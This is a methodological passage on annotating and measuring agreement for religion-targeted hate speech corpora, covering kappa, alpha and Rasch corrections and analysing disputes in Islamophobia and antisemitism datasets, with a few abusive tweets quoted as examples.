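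Warnings are the most common precaution. *AHA-Memes* told its annotators beforehand that they might see hateful content. Suvarna and colleagues also gave annotators a guide to mental-health support and paid them at least $16 an hour. These measures are cheap and sensible, but a warning helps only if people can stop without losing pay for the work they have done. Warnings and guides also don't reduce how much abuse each annotator reads. Spreading the posts over more people does, but it requires training more annotators.

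Asking annotators to draw on their own lives adds another burden. Several participants in the AXLE study told the chatbot about discrimination or religious hostility. Munir and colleagues capped the conversation at five turns and told the chatbot not to press people who gave short answers about sensitive subjects. They argue that anyone using the method at scale should count this emotional work as a burden on the worker. A team could reasonably reserve the method for a small study of disputed posts.

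Sachdeva and colleagues object to recruiting members of a minority to label abuse of their own group just because they are more sensitive to it. They prefer to train annotators from the majority to recognize what minority annotators see. This is fairer, but it may not be enough. In HS-Brexit, the Muslim annotators and the other group received the same training and still disagreed over 62 tweets, although that training wasn't designed to convey the Muslim annotators' point of view. A workable compromise is to pay a few members of the targeted group to discuss a small sample of posts, turn their explanations into rules and examples, and let a mixed team label the rest. The same members would then need to label a second small sample to check whether the training had worked.

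## Measuring agreement and judging the figure

When several people label the same posts, corpus makers usually summarise their agreement in a single score. For religion-targeted abuse, published scores run from below 0.3 to above 0.9. These scores depend partly on the annotators and the guidelines, but also heavily on which posts the team sampled and which it removed before calculating the score.

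### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts, and each marks 100 of them as hateful. They both call 60 posts hateful and 860 harmless, and they split on the other 80. Their raw agreement is 92%, which sounds impressive. However, two people who each flagged 100 posts at random would agree on about 82%, because most posts would get "not hateful" from both. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

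$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance (0.1 × 0.1 for two hateful labels plus 0.9 × 0.9 for two harmless ones).

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, uses a version for two labels that amounts to this:

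$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} \quad\text{with}\quad D_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{2\,h_i\,(m_i - h_i)}{m_i - 1} \quad\text{and}\quad D_e = \frac{2\,H\,(N - H)}{N\,(N - 1)}$$

Post *i* has *m*ᵢ labels, and *h*ᵢ of them are "hateful". All the posts together have *N* labels, of which *H* are "hateful". A unanimous post adds nothing to the sum, and a post on which three people split two to one adds 2 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 2. In the example, each of the 80 split posts also adds 2, so *D*ₒ is 160/2,000 = 0.08. *D*ₑ is about 0.18, and alpha is 0.56, the same as kappa.

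The choice between them depends mostly on which annotators labelled which posts. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends Cohen's kappa for two annotators who label the same posts and Fleiss' kappa for three or more, provided that every post has the same number of labels. Alpha also works when some labels are missing, as often happens with crowd workers, and when the labels have an order, such as mild and severe.

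Alpha and Cohen's kappa are only approximately equal for two annotators with no missing labels, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha uses the annotators' pooled labels to estimate chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rate of flagging posts. If one annotator had flagged 60 posts and the other 140, with the same 80 disagreements, kappa would be 0.563 and alpha 0.556. A difference that small rarely matters, so a large gap usually means the two were not calculated on the same basis.

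### How the choice of posts changes the score

If 400 of the posts that both annotators called harmless are replaced with 400 openly hateful ones that both recognise, each annotator marks half the posts as hateful. They still agree on 92% of the posts and disagree about the same 80. But chance agreement has fallen to 50%, so kappa rises to 0.84.

A keyword search for slurs tends to raise kappa because it fills a corpus with obvious hate. A search for neutral words such as "Islam" can lower it by excluding posts nobody would dispute, such as those about football and the weather. Removing 800 such posts from the original sample lowers kappa to 0.20.

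| Sample | Both say hateful | Split | Both say harmless | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that the second annotator repeats a "hateful" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 860 | 92% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 400 harmless posts swapped for obvious hate | 460 | 80 | 460 | 92% | 0.84 | 92% |
| 800 undisputed harmless posts removed | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60% | 0.20 | 60% |

The last column is worth calculating for any corpus in which hate is rare. It equals the F1 that one annotator would get if the other's labels were the gold labels, and it doesn't change when a team adds or removes posts that everyone agrees are harmless. But it rises with the amount of obvious hate, so it can't make corpora collected with different search terms fully comparable.

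Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on prevalence, so the two measures can produce very different values for the same labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study unrelated to hate speech, annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their agreement on it was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1.

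Treating the higher number as the true one would be a mistake. In the invented example, AC1 ranks the original sample above the one with more obvious hate, 0.90 to 0.84, even though an annotator in the original sample repeats a colleague's "hateful" label only 60% of the time. Most of the agreement reflected in AC1 is on harmless posts. People building a detector care mainly about the hateful ones, so the low kappa is a more useful warning for them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) offers the sensible compromise of publishing raw agreement beside the corrected scores when one label dominates.

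### Where the thresholds come from

Papers usually interpret their scores with one of two scales. The biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the better-known one in 1977. On their scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They created the labels to discuss an example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

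The stricter scale is associated with Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for the analysis of media content. Vidgen's doctoral thesis, *Tweeting Islamophobia* (2019), gives the usual version, in which an alpha below 0.67 is insufficient, 0.67 to 0.80 is tentative and anything higher is definite agreement. Neither scale is based on evidence about how good labels must be to train a detector or to study religious hatred.

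The scales also contradict each other. A score of 0.65 is "substantial" on one and insufficient on the other, even though kappa and alpha are nearly equal on the same two-way labels. Researchers also apply the same scale inconsistently. Ramponi and colleagues call a kappa of 0.6530 moderate, while Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, call 0.6521 substantial.

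Such cut-offs remain in use because they are convenient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable and one above 0.8 as strong. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, allows values around 0.4 when the underlying truth is uncertain, especially in large datasets where errors can average out. Many posts about religion involve that kind of uncertainty, but the exception could also be used to excuse almost any score. In the invented example, swapping in obvious hate was enough to raise the annotators' agreement from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

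A better yardstick is how well annotators agree with themselves. After labelling 4,000 tweets for the Islamophobia corpus of Vidgen and Yasseri, the three annotators labelled 100 of their early tweets again, which took only 300 extra labels. Vidgen reports that each annotator matched their own earlier labels with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.93. People are unlikely to agree with one another more than they agree with themselves, so the kappa of 0.84 between these annotators was probably close to the best they could have achieved.

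### Published figures for religion-targeted abuse

Few corpora deal only with religion, so the table below also includes some that cover it among other targets. One of the earliest is a 2018 corpus of about 6,100 Arabic tweets, which Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra collected by searching for the names of religious groups. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) gives its agreement rates. Zaghouani and Biswas (2025), in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis*, labelled 10,000 Arabic tweets for offensive content and for targets that include religion.

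| Corpus | Judgement | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Yasseri, English | No, weak or strong Islamophobia | Fleiss' kappa | 0.84 |
| | Weak Islamophobia | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 |
| | Strong Islamophobia | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 |
| *Beyond Binary*, Twitter | Severity of Islamophobia | Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 |
| *Beyond Binary*, Reddit | Severity of Islamophobia | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 |
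| Holtermann and colleagues, English | Islamophobia in whole arguments | Kappa | 0.72 |
| Albadi and colleagues, Arabic | Religious hate or not | Raw agreement | 81% |
| | Religious group targeted | Raw agreement | 55% |
| Zaghouani and Biswas, Arabic | Offensive or not | Agreement score | 0.86 |
| | Targets of hate | Agreement score | 0.71 |
| Bokaei and colleagues, Persian | Hate or not | Fleiss' kappa | 0.69 |
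| | Target of hate | Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 |
| | Implicit hate | Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 |
| Ramponi and colleagues, Italian | Abusive or not | Cohen's kappa | 0.65 |
| | Religious hate or not | Cohen's kappa | 0.57 |
| Ramponi and colleagues, English | Abusive or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.27 |
| | Religious hate or not | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 |
| Kaur and colleagues, Punjabi | Toxic or not | Fleiss' kappa | 0.65 |
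| | Religious toxicity | Fleiss' kappa | None |

The 81% agreement on religious hate in Arabic is probably worse than the 0.69 for hate in Persian, though it looks higher. *Exploratory Arabic Offensive Language Dataset Analysis* (2021) counts 2,762 hateful and 3,375 other tweets in the Arabic corpus, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 50%. If the 81% is the average for pairs of annotators, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62.

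The 55% agreement on the group targeted is harder to convert to kappa without the number of tweets about each group. Six equally common groups would give a kappa of 0.46, and three would give about 0.33. According to Ramponi and colleagues, the six groups listed Muslims, Sunnis and Shia separately. An attack on Shia Muslims could reasonably go under two of these, so some of the disagreement may be due to the list of labels rather than to the tweets.

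For the corpus of Vidgen and Yasseri, alpha is 0.895 but kappa is only 0.837. They differ because Vidgen calculated alpha for ordered labels, as he states in his thesis. With 12,000 labels and none missing, the two would otherwise be practically identical. Fleiss' kappa counts every disagreement equally, whereas ordered alpha penalises a disagreement between "none" and "strong" more than one between "weak" and "strong". Random labelling would often produce the larger gap, while the annotators presumably differed mostly by one step, so ordered alpha makes their disagreements look smaller in comparison with chance. For comparing this corpus with others, 0.837 is the right figure.

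According to the thesis, the raw agreement of 89.9% is the share of tweets on which all three annotators chose the same label (3,596 of 4,000). This is a stricter test than agreement between pairs. If nearly all the splits were two to one, pairs of annotators agreed on about 93% of tweets on average.

An earlier trial on 200 tweets shows that an overall percentage can mislead. All three annotators chose the same label for 86% of the tweets, but for only 11 of the 39 in which at least one of them saw Islamophobia. They were better at recognising Islamophobia than at grading it. The published counts imply that all three saw some Islamophobia in 25 tweets, and that they disagreed about its strength in more than half of those.

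They then discussed their disagreements and added examples to the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.62 in the trial to 0.84 in the full study, and for weak Islamophobia it rose from 0.31 to 0.74. (The 0.31 comes from a table in the thesis. The text gives 0.59, but the table's score for non-Islamophobic tweets fits the published counts better.) The revised guidelines probably explain much of the increase. But the trial used only tweets from far-right accounts and followers of the British National Party, while a quarter of the full sample came from a keyword search and the rest from a wider range of accounts. Some of the increase could therefore be due to the difference in samples.

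In the full study, annotators still agreed much less on weak Islamophobia than on strong. Prevalence can't explain this gap, because the two labels were about equally common (12% and 10% of tweets). Weak Islamophobia borders on both of the other labels, so it is probably harder to judge.

One of the rules behind these high scores is open to dispute. Vidgen's guidelines list "Muslim terrorists attack London Bridge" as an example of weak Islamophobia, on the grounds that naming the attackers' religion implicitly connects all Muslims with terrorism. Someone who reads the sentence as an ordinary headline would object to the label, however consistently annotators applied it.

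In Bokaei and colleagues' corpus of Persian tweets, annotators agreed least on hate that relies on a cultural or historical reference (0.43, compared with 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language). They often differed in whether they recognised the reference. Recognising religious abuse can also require knowledge of a scripture or an old sectarian quarrel. The 0.43 estimate is rather uncertain because it is based on roughly 100 tweets. Only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, and just under half of those use such references.

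The Persian corpus has no separate agreement score for religious hate. Only about 200 of its 10,000 tweets have religion as a target, so the score of 0.60 for targets mostly reflects how well annotators agreed on political ones, which are far more common. They could have disagreed about most of the religious tweets without lowering the score much.

### Agreement after filtering

The English tweets in Ramponi and colleagues' corpus have the oddest pair of agreement scores in the table. Crowd workers barely agreed on whether a tweet was abusive (0.27) but agreed closely on whether it was religious hate (0.84). This seems impossible, since religious hate is a form of abuse.

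This is because the workers answered the two questions about different sets of tweets. In the first stage, up to five workers decided whether each tweet was abusive and what kind of target it had. Only tweets that a majority judged to be abuse of a protected group went on to the next stage, so the hard question was already settled when workers said which kind of group it was. The researchers had also found all the tweets by searching for religious terms, so "religious hate" was often the obvious answer. The 0.84 therefore measures how well people can tell religious hate from racism or misogyny in tweets that others have already judged to be abuse.

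The researchers also removed tweets when a majority of second-stage workers objected to the earlier decision. They required at least three labels per tweet and a majority at every stage except the last, and ended up with 7,028 of the original 8,000 tweets. If they calculated alpha on the remaining tweets, even the 0.27 excludes some of the most disputed ones.

The Italian tweets are a useful comparison because no such filter came before the question about religion. Two experts labelled a fifth of the corpus, and their agreement was lower for religious hate (0.57) than for abuse in general (0.65). The languages, annotators and measures all differ, so we can't infer what the English score would have been without the filter. But the Italian result suggests that 0.84 far overstates how well people can tell religious hate from ordinary tweets about religion, which is what most users care about.

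Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow produced the high score, but a reader who sees only the number would not know this. They also released the individual votes, which is good practice. But nobody asked annotators the second-stage question about tweets removed in the first stage, so readers can't use the votes to measure agreement on that question for those tweets.

The 0.27 needs interpreting too. It describes how well one worker's label predicts another's, while the gold label combines several votes and is usually more reliable. A standard formula from psychological testing, known as Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of an average of *k* votes from the reliability *r* of a single one:

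$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For *r* = 0.27, averaging five votes gives a reliability of about 0.65, and averaging three gives about 0.52. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a measured improvement of this kind, from an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grades to a reliability of 0.802 for panel averages. A low alpha is therefore less of a problem when a corpus has many votes per post.

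But the formula treats disagreement as random noise around a common answer. If annotators disagree because of their backgrounds, as they may have in HS-Brexit, extra votes from the same pool only make the labels a more reliable measure of that pool's opinion. Ramponi and colleagues think their workers' attitudes and backgrounds are the more likely cause of disagreement, since they had tested every worker on tweets with known answers and discarded the labels of those who failed. If they are right, 0.65 overestimates how well another pool would reproduce the labels.

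### When religious abuse is rare

Kaur and colleagues cut Punjabi songs into segments of about 30 seconds and labelled them for toxic content, with religious insults as one of eight categories. To measure agreement, four annotators each labelled the same 158 segments. None of them marked any segment as religious, so observed agreement and chance agreement for that category were both 100%, and kappa became zero divided by zero. The paper correctly lists the score as "not estimable".

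None of the 2,396 segments in the full collection has a religious label, so a different choice of shared segments wouldn't have included one either. We therefore can't use the corpus to find out whether these annotators would agree about religious abuse in songs. Its overall kappa of 0.65 for toxicity is not a substitute, since 76% of the toxic segments involve violence.

The category for caste abuse has a kappa of −0.0016, which is exactly the score that would result if one annotator had ticked the box for one segment and the other 631 votes had all been "no". A kappa near zero can therefore occur even when annotators almost always agree. The paper suggests that caste references may be hard to interpret without context, which may well be true, but a single vote is not evidence for it.

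Teams often save money by measuring agreement on a small shared sample, but this works poorly for rare labels. If 1% of posts contain religious abuse, a random sample of 158 will have one or two examples, and a team would need about 5,000 posts to find 50. Searching for posts about religion and having several people label those is cheaper. The resulting score will apply only to posts found that way, for the same reason that removing undisputed posts changed kappa in the invented example.

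### What a corpus should report

A user interested in abuse of one religion needs the agreement score for that religion, and separate scores for any labels within it, such as threats or stereotypes. Vidgen and Yasseri's separate scores for weak and strong Islamophobia are a good model. Researchers should calculate these scores from the annotators' independent labels, before any discussion or tie-breaking, because discussion may bring annotators to agree on a post without making the guidelines any clearer. Ramponi and colleagues did this with their Italian tweets. If researchers removed any posts at earlier stages, they should report how many beside the score.

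Each score also needs an interval, since it is an estimate from a sample. In the 1,000-post example, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.64 when each annotator marks 10% of posts as hateful, and from 0.81 to 0.87 when each marks half. Scores for rare labels are therefore less certain as well as lower. Vidgen and Yasseri, Ramponi and colleagues, Bokaei and colleagues, and Kaur and colleagues all report scores without intervals. The Italian score of 0.57 on religious hate comes from about 600 tweets, so a range of roughly 0.48 to 0.65 is plausible.

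An interval of this kind accounts for the choice of posts but not for the choice of annotators. A team can partly check the effect of that second choice by recalculating alpha with each annotator left out in turn, as *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* does. Its alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whoever was left out, so no single person was responsible for the result. The check is crude with only three annotators, but it would reveal one who disagreed with the other two.

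Suppose two annotators independently label 2,000 random posts, and no post concerns more than one religion. A useful report would look like this:

| Target of abuse | Both say yes | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 120 | 60 | 97.0% | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Jews | 30 | 20 | 99.0% | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Christians | 4 | 12 | 99.4% | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.67 |
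| Any of the three | 154 | 92 | 95.4% | 0.74 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

If the team published only the last row, users would reasonably assume that the labels were about equally consistent for all three religions. The row for Christians has the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa, and its interval is wide enough to include both near-chance and fairly good agreement. The team should find and label more posts about Christians before making any claim about that label.

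## Finding the cause of a disagreement and settling the label

An agreement score measures how often annotators disagree, but a team needs to know why they disagree before it can decide what to do with a disputed post. If one annotator mislabeled the post because they were tired, the team should correct the label. If both understood the post but one has a higher threshold for calling something abuse, there may be nothing to correct.

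### Four causes of disagreement

Most disputes over religion-targeted abuse have one of four causes, and a team can usually identify the cause by asking the annotators a question or two.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or fatigue | The annotator changes the label on a second look, without learning anything new | Correcting the label |
| Missing context or knowledge | One annotator can point to a fact that the other didn't have | Showing everyone the fact and asking again |
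| Rejection of the definition | Both agree on what the definition requires, but one thinks the definition is wrong | Applying the definition and recording the objection |
| Different threshold | Both describe the post in the same way, but only one thinks it is bad enough to count | Writing a more specific rule, or keeping both labels |

Annotator mistakes seem to cause most disagreements when the posts are clear and the rules are explicit. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the HateCheck test posts to other languages, and its language experts attributed the vast majority of disagreements to annotators failing to apply the guidelines. The experts were judging disagreements with gold labels they had set themselves, but their explanation is believable because the posts were written to have obvious answers.

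Asking annotators to label the same posts again helps separate mistakes from settled opinions. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a corpus of abuse aimed at chatbots, annotators agreed poorly with one another about whether abuse was implicit, but moderately well with their own earlier labels. If carelessness were the only cause, they would have contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted one another.

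It is harder to tell whether an annotator rejects the definition or just has a high threshold. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites research in which people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech. An annotator who appeals to free speech over a post about Muslims could object to the definition on principle or could be excusing abuse of a group they dislike. A team can check by giving the same annotator a matching post about Christians, since a principled objection should apply to both.

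### A procedure that records the reasons

Günther Jikeli's group at Indiana University labels tweets about Jews and Israel with a procedure that makes these causes easier to identify. *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling, 2019) describes a trial on two random samples. *Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023) describes the later corpus of 6,941 tweets, of which 1,250 (18%) were labeled antisemitic.

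Annotators look at each tweet live on Twitter, with its images, links, thread and replies. They choose between "confident antisemitic", "probably antisemitic", "probably not antisemitic", "confident not antisemitic" and "don't know". An annotator who picks either antisemitic label must also select the paragraph of the IHRA definition that applies. Annotators who can't find a suitable paragraph have to label the tweet not antisemitic, but can tick a box to record that they disagree with the definition. They can also tick the box when the definition covers a tweet they consider harmless.

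Annotators use a separate scale to rate how negative the tweet is towards Jews, Judaism or Israel, so they can record hostility without stretching the definition to cover it. Under the rules, they also judge how readers are likely to understand a tweet and ignore what the sender intended. In the trial, they came across a bot that posts random lines from Shakespeare, including "Hebrew, a Jew, and not worth the name of a Christian." The bot's programmer almost certainly meant no harm, but the line might still convey contempt for Jews.

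Two annotators label each sample and then discuss every tweet that only one of them called antisemitic. If they still disagree, the team drops the tweet. The whole team also meets weekly to talk about difficult tweets.

Requiring annotators to choose a paragraph is useful even when they agree on the label. For an earlier and smaller release of the corpus, the team compared the paragraphs that annotators had chosen for tweets they both called antisemitic. Among tweets found with the word "Jews", the choices matched 79% of the time. The mismatches aren't necessarily disagreements, because annotators could choose only one paragraph and several might fit, but yes-or-no labels alone wouldn't have shown that the annotators gave different reasons.

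### What lay behind the disputed tweets

Two annotators labelled each sample in the 2019 trial.

| | "Jew*" sample, annotator B | "Jew*" sample, annotator G | "Israel" sample, annotator D | "Israel" sample, annotator J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled | 172 | 172 | 247 | 247 |
| Confident antisemitic | 10 | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Probably antisemitic | 21 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Calling out antisemitism | 25 | 36 | 12 | 4 |

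Annotators B and G were confident about almost the same number of antisemitic tweets, and nearly all of the gap between them is in the "probably" row. Jikeli and colleagues attribute this partly to B being less familiar with the ways people denounce antisemitism and the organisations that do so, though a lower threshold could also explain the gap. In one case, B labelled as antisemitic a tweet from MEMRI, an institute that tracks antisemitism in Middle Eastern media. G recognised that the tweet reported a politician's talk in order to expose it.

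Another dispute concerned a tweet from an account called syria-updates, which shared an article about a Syrian attack on Israeli forces in the Golan Heights. D labelled the tweet antisemitic and J labelled it probably not antisemitic, apparently because only one of them had read the article. It claims that the media read "directly from the Israeli script", which the team counts as the old stereotype of Jewish control of the media, applied to Israel. Reading the article would have given J this missing fact, but J could still have argued that an accusation about a government's influence on the press is not about Jews. Supplying context sometimes only reveals that annotators disagree about the threshold for calling a tweet antisemitic.

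More context can also suggest that a tweet is not antisemitic. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, one user listed the gunman's swastika and his hatred of Jews, Muslims and Black people, and asked why nobody talked about them. Another user replied that the neighbourhood and school had a large Jewish population. G took this reply as a claim that Jews were suppressing the story, while B thought it was probably not antisemitic. The user who wrote it turned out to be a frequent critic of bigotry and was most likely adding evidence that the gunman had targeted Jews.

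Annotators B and G disagreed about a tweet that called Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's Jewish son-in-law, "a Jew/Nazi Hitler would've been proud of". B thought it probably demonised a Jewish person and played down Nazi ideology, while G didn't see enough evidence of either. Both could see what the tweet said, and no link or thread would have resolved the disagreement, so they seem to have differed in how much evidence they required.

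Checking only the disputed tweets would miss some doubtful labels. For example, both annotators labelled as antisemitic a tweet in which a Malaysian model warned that "Pikachu" sounds like "pick a Jew" and is part of a plot to corrupt young Muslims. Some people who replied took it as a joke about conspiracy theories and others took it seriously, and the researchers could not establish whether the author was joking. The annotators agreed because the rule about likely readers let them label the tweet without knowing what it meant.

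Disputes over the definition itself were "relatively rare" in the trial. The annotators had all taken classes on antisemitism and had discussed their interpretations of the IHRA text in earlier rounds, so they are a poor guide to more varied groups. A team with both supporters and critics of the definition would probably tick the disagreement box far more often, especially for tweets about Israel.

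### Agreement before and after discussion

For the 2023 corpus, Jikeli and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 before discussion. If annotators were flagging about 18% of tweets at that stage, as in the final corpus, they would have disagreed on roughly one tweet in ten, or about 700. The annotators settled nearly all of these through discussion, so the team dropped only a few.

The reasons given for the initial disagreements are fatigue, missing context and overlooked details. None involves annotators applying different thresholds or rejecting the definition. That may be accurate for a well-trained team, but people who have just been persuaded may also remember a difference of opinion as an oversight. Recording each annotator's reason before the discussion starts would make the explanation more reliable.

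The team argues that kappa doesn't suit its corpus because kappa assumes independent labels and would be close to 1 after discussion. The team is right not to report the later figure as a measure of reliability. But the earlier 0.66 is useful to others because it indicates how closely one trained person's labels match another's. Measuring how reproducible the final labels are would require a second pair of annotators to label and discuss the same tweets independently.

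The team also counts "don't know" as not antisemitic, so some negative examples are tweets that nobody understood. It releases the text of each tweet but not the thread or linked article, although annotators used both. If a label depends on a linked article, as D's label for the syria-updates tweet did in the 2019 trial, a detector trained on the text alone can't learn the reason for it.

Annotators also can't recover context that has disappeared. In the 2019 trial, the two samples shrank from 400 tweets each to 172 and 247, partly because some tweets had been deleted. Jikeli and colleagues looked at the saved text of the deleted tweets and thought many were probably antisemitic, so requiring live context may have removed some of the worst abuse.

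### Disputes that nobody could check

Many teams have only the text of a post to work with. In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label 798 tweets that an earlier project had classed as implicitly abusive. The annotators chose between abuse of an identity group, other abuse and no abuse, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54.

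Three of the most disputed tweets received all three labels, with no clear majority. One congratulates someone on "Great Gun Control!" and a steady hand, and includes a link. Another thanks "Father God" that Americans will begin to see the truth about government corruption, and the third mocks calls for gun control. Parent and colleagues point out that all three tweets mention other users and are probably replies, and they attribute the disagreement to the missing threads. This is plausible, especially for the first tweet, which could be sarcasm or a compliment on someone's shooting. But unlike Jikeli's group, they had no threads to open, so they couldn't test this explanation.

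The disputed tweets are about politics, and the one that mentions God doesn't seem to attack a religion. But one of the team's rules would also apply to religious posts. It counts calling people stupid for supporting gun control as identity abuse, but not saying "Gun control is stupid." Applied to religion, the rule would treat contempt for people who believe in the Trinity as identity abuse, but not contempt for the doctrine itself. An annotator who considers a faith inseparable from the believer might understand this rule and still reject it.

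With five annotators and three labels, votes can split two, two and one. The team's single-label version has a label for all 798 tweets, so the team must have settled the ties in some way. Another version includes all five votes, so users can find the ties and decide on the labels themselves.

### Ways of settling a label

A simple majority vote is the most common method of settling a disputed label in the survey by Wang and colleagues (48 of 135 corpora), followed by bringing in further annotators (27), discarding disputed posts (9) and holding meetings (8). A few corpora use a different rule for counting votes, such as resolving ties in favour of the hateful label.

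Majority voting takes little effort and corrects random mistakes well. If three annotators each mislabel a random 10% of posts, the majority will be wrong on only about 3%. Voting works much less well when the mistakes have a common cause. If two of the three annotators don't recognise a report by an organisation like MEMRI, they will outvote the one who does.

A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet for *Latent Hatred* (2021) as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. They reached a majority on 95.3% of tweets but were unanimous on only 45.6%, so about half of the tweets were labelled by a two-to-one vote.

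Another annotator can break a tie, and an expert may know something the others missed. In a dispute about the threshold, however, an extra vote only adds another opinion. If a single adjudicator decides every dispute, the decisions will be consistent, but the corpus will reflect that person's threshold. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, note that the "expert" is often one of the study's authors.

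Meetings are the best way to find the cause of a disagreement, because annotators have to explain their labels. They are also slow, and a confident or senior member can win by persistence. The discussion is most valuable if it leads to a better rule. According to Wang and colleagues, the makers of 24 corpora held meetings for quality control, but only 10 of the 24 explicitly mention refining the guidelines as a result.

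*ConvAbuse* invited its annotators, eight gender studies students, to discuss examples with low agreement but did not force them to settle on a label. That fits a corpus meant to preserve different judgements. Jikeli's group sought agreement, which made sense because they wanted to apply one definition strictly.

Discarding every disputed post leaves a cleaner corpus, but one that is easier to classify than real-world posts. Jikeli's group would have lost around 700 tweets, and Holtermann and colleagues would have lost many of the arguments that separate Islam from Muslims. Detectors would then never be tested on the posts moderators most need help with. Dropping a post only after a serious attempt to resolve the dispute does much less damage.

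A soft label keeps the distribution of votes, so if two of three annotators mark a text as abusive, its label is 0.67. This is more informative than a majority label, but it is a rough estimate when only three people vote. Soft labels also include slips, so a user can't tell from 0.67 whether the third annotator disagreed on principle or clicked the wrong button.

A team can instead release one label for each group of annotators. For the 62 tweets in HS-Brexit on which the Muslim annotators and the control group completely disagreed, this would produce two clear labels in place of a tie. But the team has to know which group each annotator belongs to, and Wang and colleagues found no demographic information reported for 78 of the 135 corpora they surveyed. Each group also needs enough members for its label to represent more than a few individuals.

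### Correcting for strict and lenient annotators

Annotators sometimes disagree because one flags posts more readily than another. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Giorgi and colleagues used to compare annotators of different religions, is designed to correct for this. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single yes-or-no label with a continuous score that runs from supportive speech and counter-speech through neutral remarks to hostility, dehumanization, violence and calls for genocide.

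Annotators answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it is respectful, dehumanizes a group or calls for violence. A statistical model then uses the answers to estimate the comment's score (θ) and each annotator's severity (α), which here means their reluctance to call things hateful. Each annotator rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared set of 70, so that annotators could be compared. Researchers later used the same model to study annotators' identities.

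The correction is easiest to see with a single yes-or-no question of average difficulty. If *p* is the probability that an annotator answers "yes", the model becomes

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \alpha$$

The same vote is stronger evidence of hate from annotators who are reluctant to flag comments than from those who flag them readily. If three annotators with the same severity α split two to one in favour of "yes", the best estimate of θ is the value that makes *p* equal to two thirds, which is α + log 2, or about α + 0.69. If all three flag comments readily (α = −1), the estimate is −0.31, and an annotator of average severity would answer "yes" about 42% of the time. If all three are reluctant (α = 1), the estimate is 1.69 and the figure is 84%.

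Kennedy and colleagues argue that good annotators don't need to give the same answers as long as each applies a consistent standard. Their comment scores have a reliability of 94%, although Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, found a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every question in its original form. These results can both be true because individual answers vary a lot, but the model combines ten answers from several people and explains part of the variation by annotators' severity. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that reliable scores can still be biased, because annotators can agree on a biased judgement.

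The model can also distinguish a strict annotator from a careless one. A fit statistic compares each person's answers with the model's predictions. The expected value is 1, and a much higher value means the answers are erratic. Sachdeva and colleagues removed people with values outside the range 0.37 to 1.9, along with those who finished too quickly or failed other checks. That left 8,472 of 11,143 annotators and 39,565 of 50,070 comments. This filter should mostly keep people with unusual but coherent views, whom a comparison with the majority would penalise.

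However, the correction assumes that each annotator is about equally severe on all comments. In the simplified model, the score depends only on how many people said "yes" and how severe the panel was, not on which annotators said it. If two panels have the same severities and the same number of "yes" answers, a comment that only the Muslim annotators flag gets the same score as one that only the others flag. An annotator who is strict about abuse of Christians and relaxed about abuse of Muslims would look average.

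Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) show in *Rating the Raters* that this can happen with language models. They placed nine models on the human scale, and all nine flagged comments about Muslims even more readily than their general severity predicted. A researcher can add a separate term for each target group, as they did, but then needs enough labels from each annotator on each group. Each human annotator labelled 26 comments, which would rarely be enough for religion.

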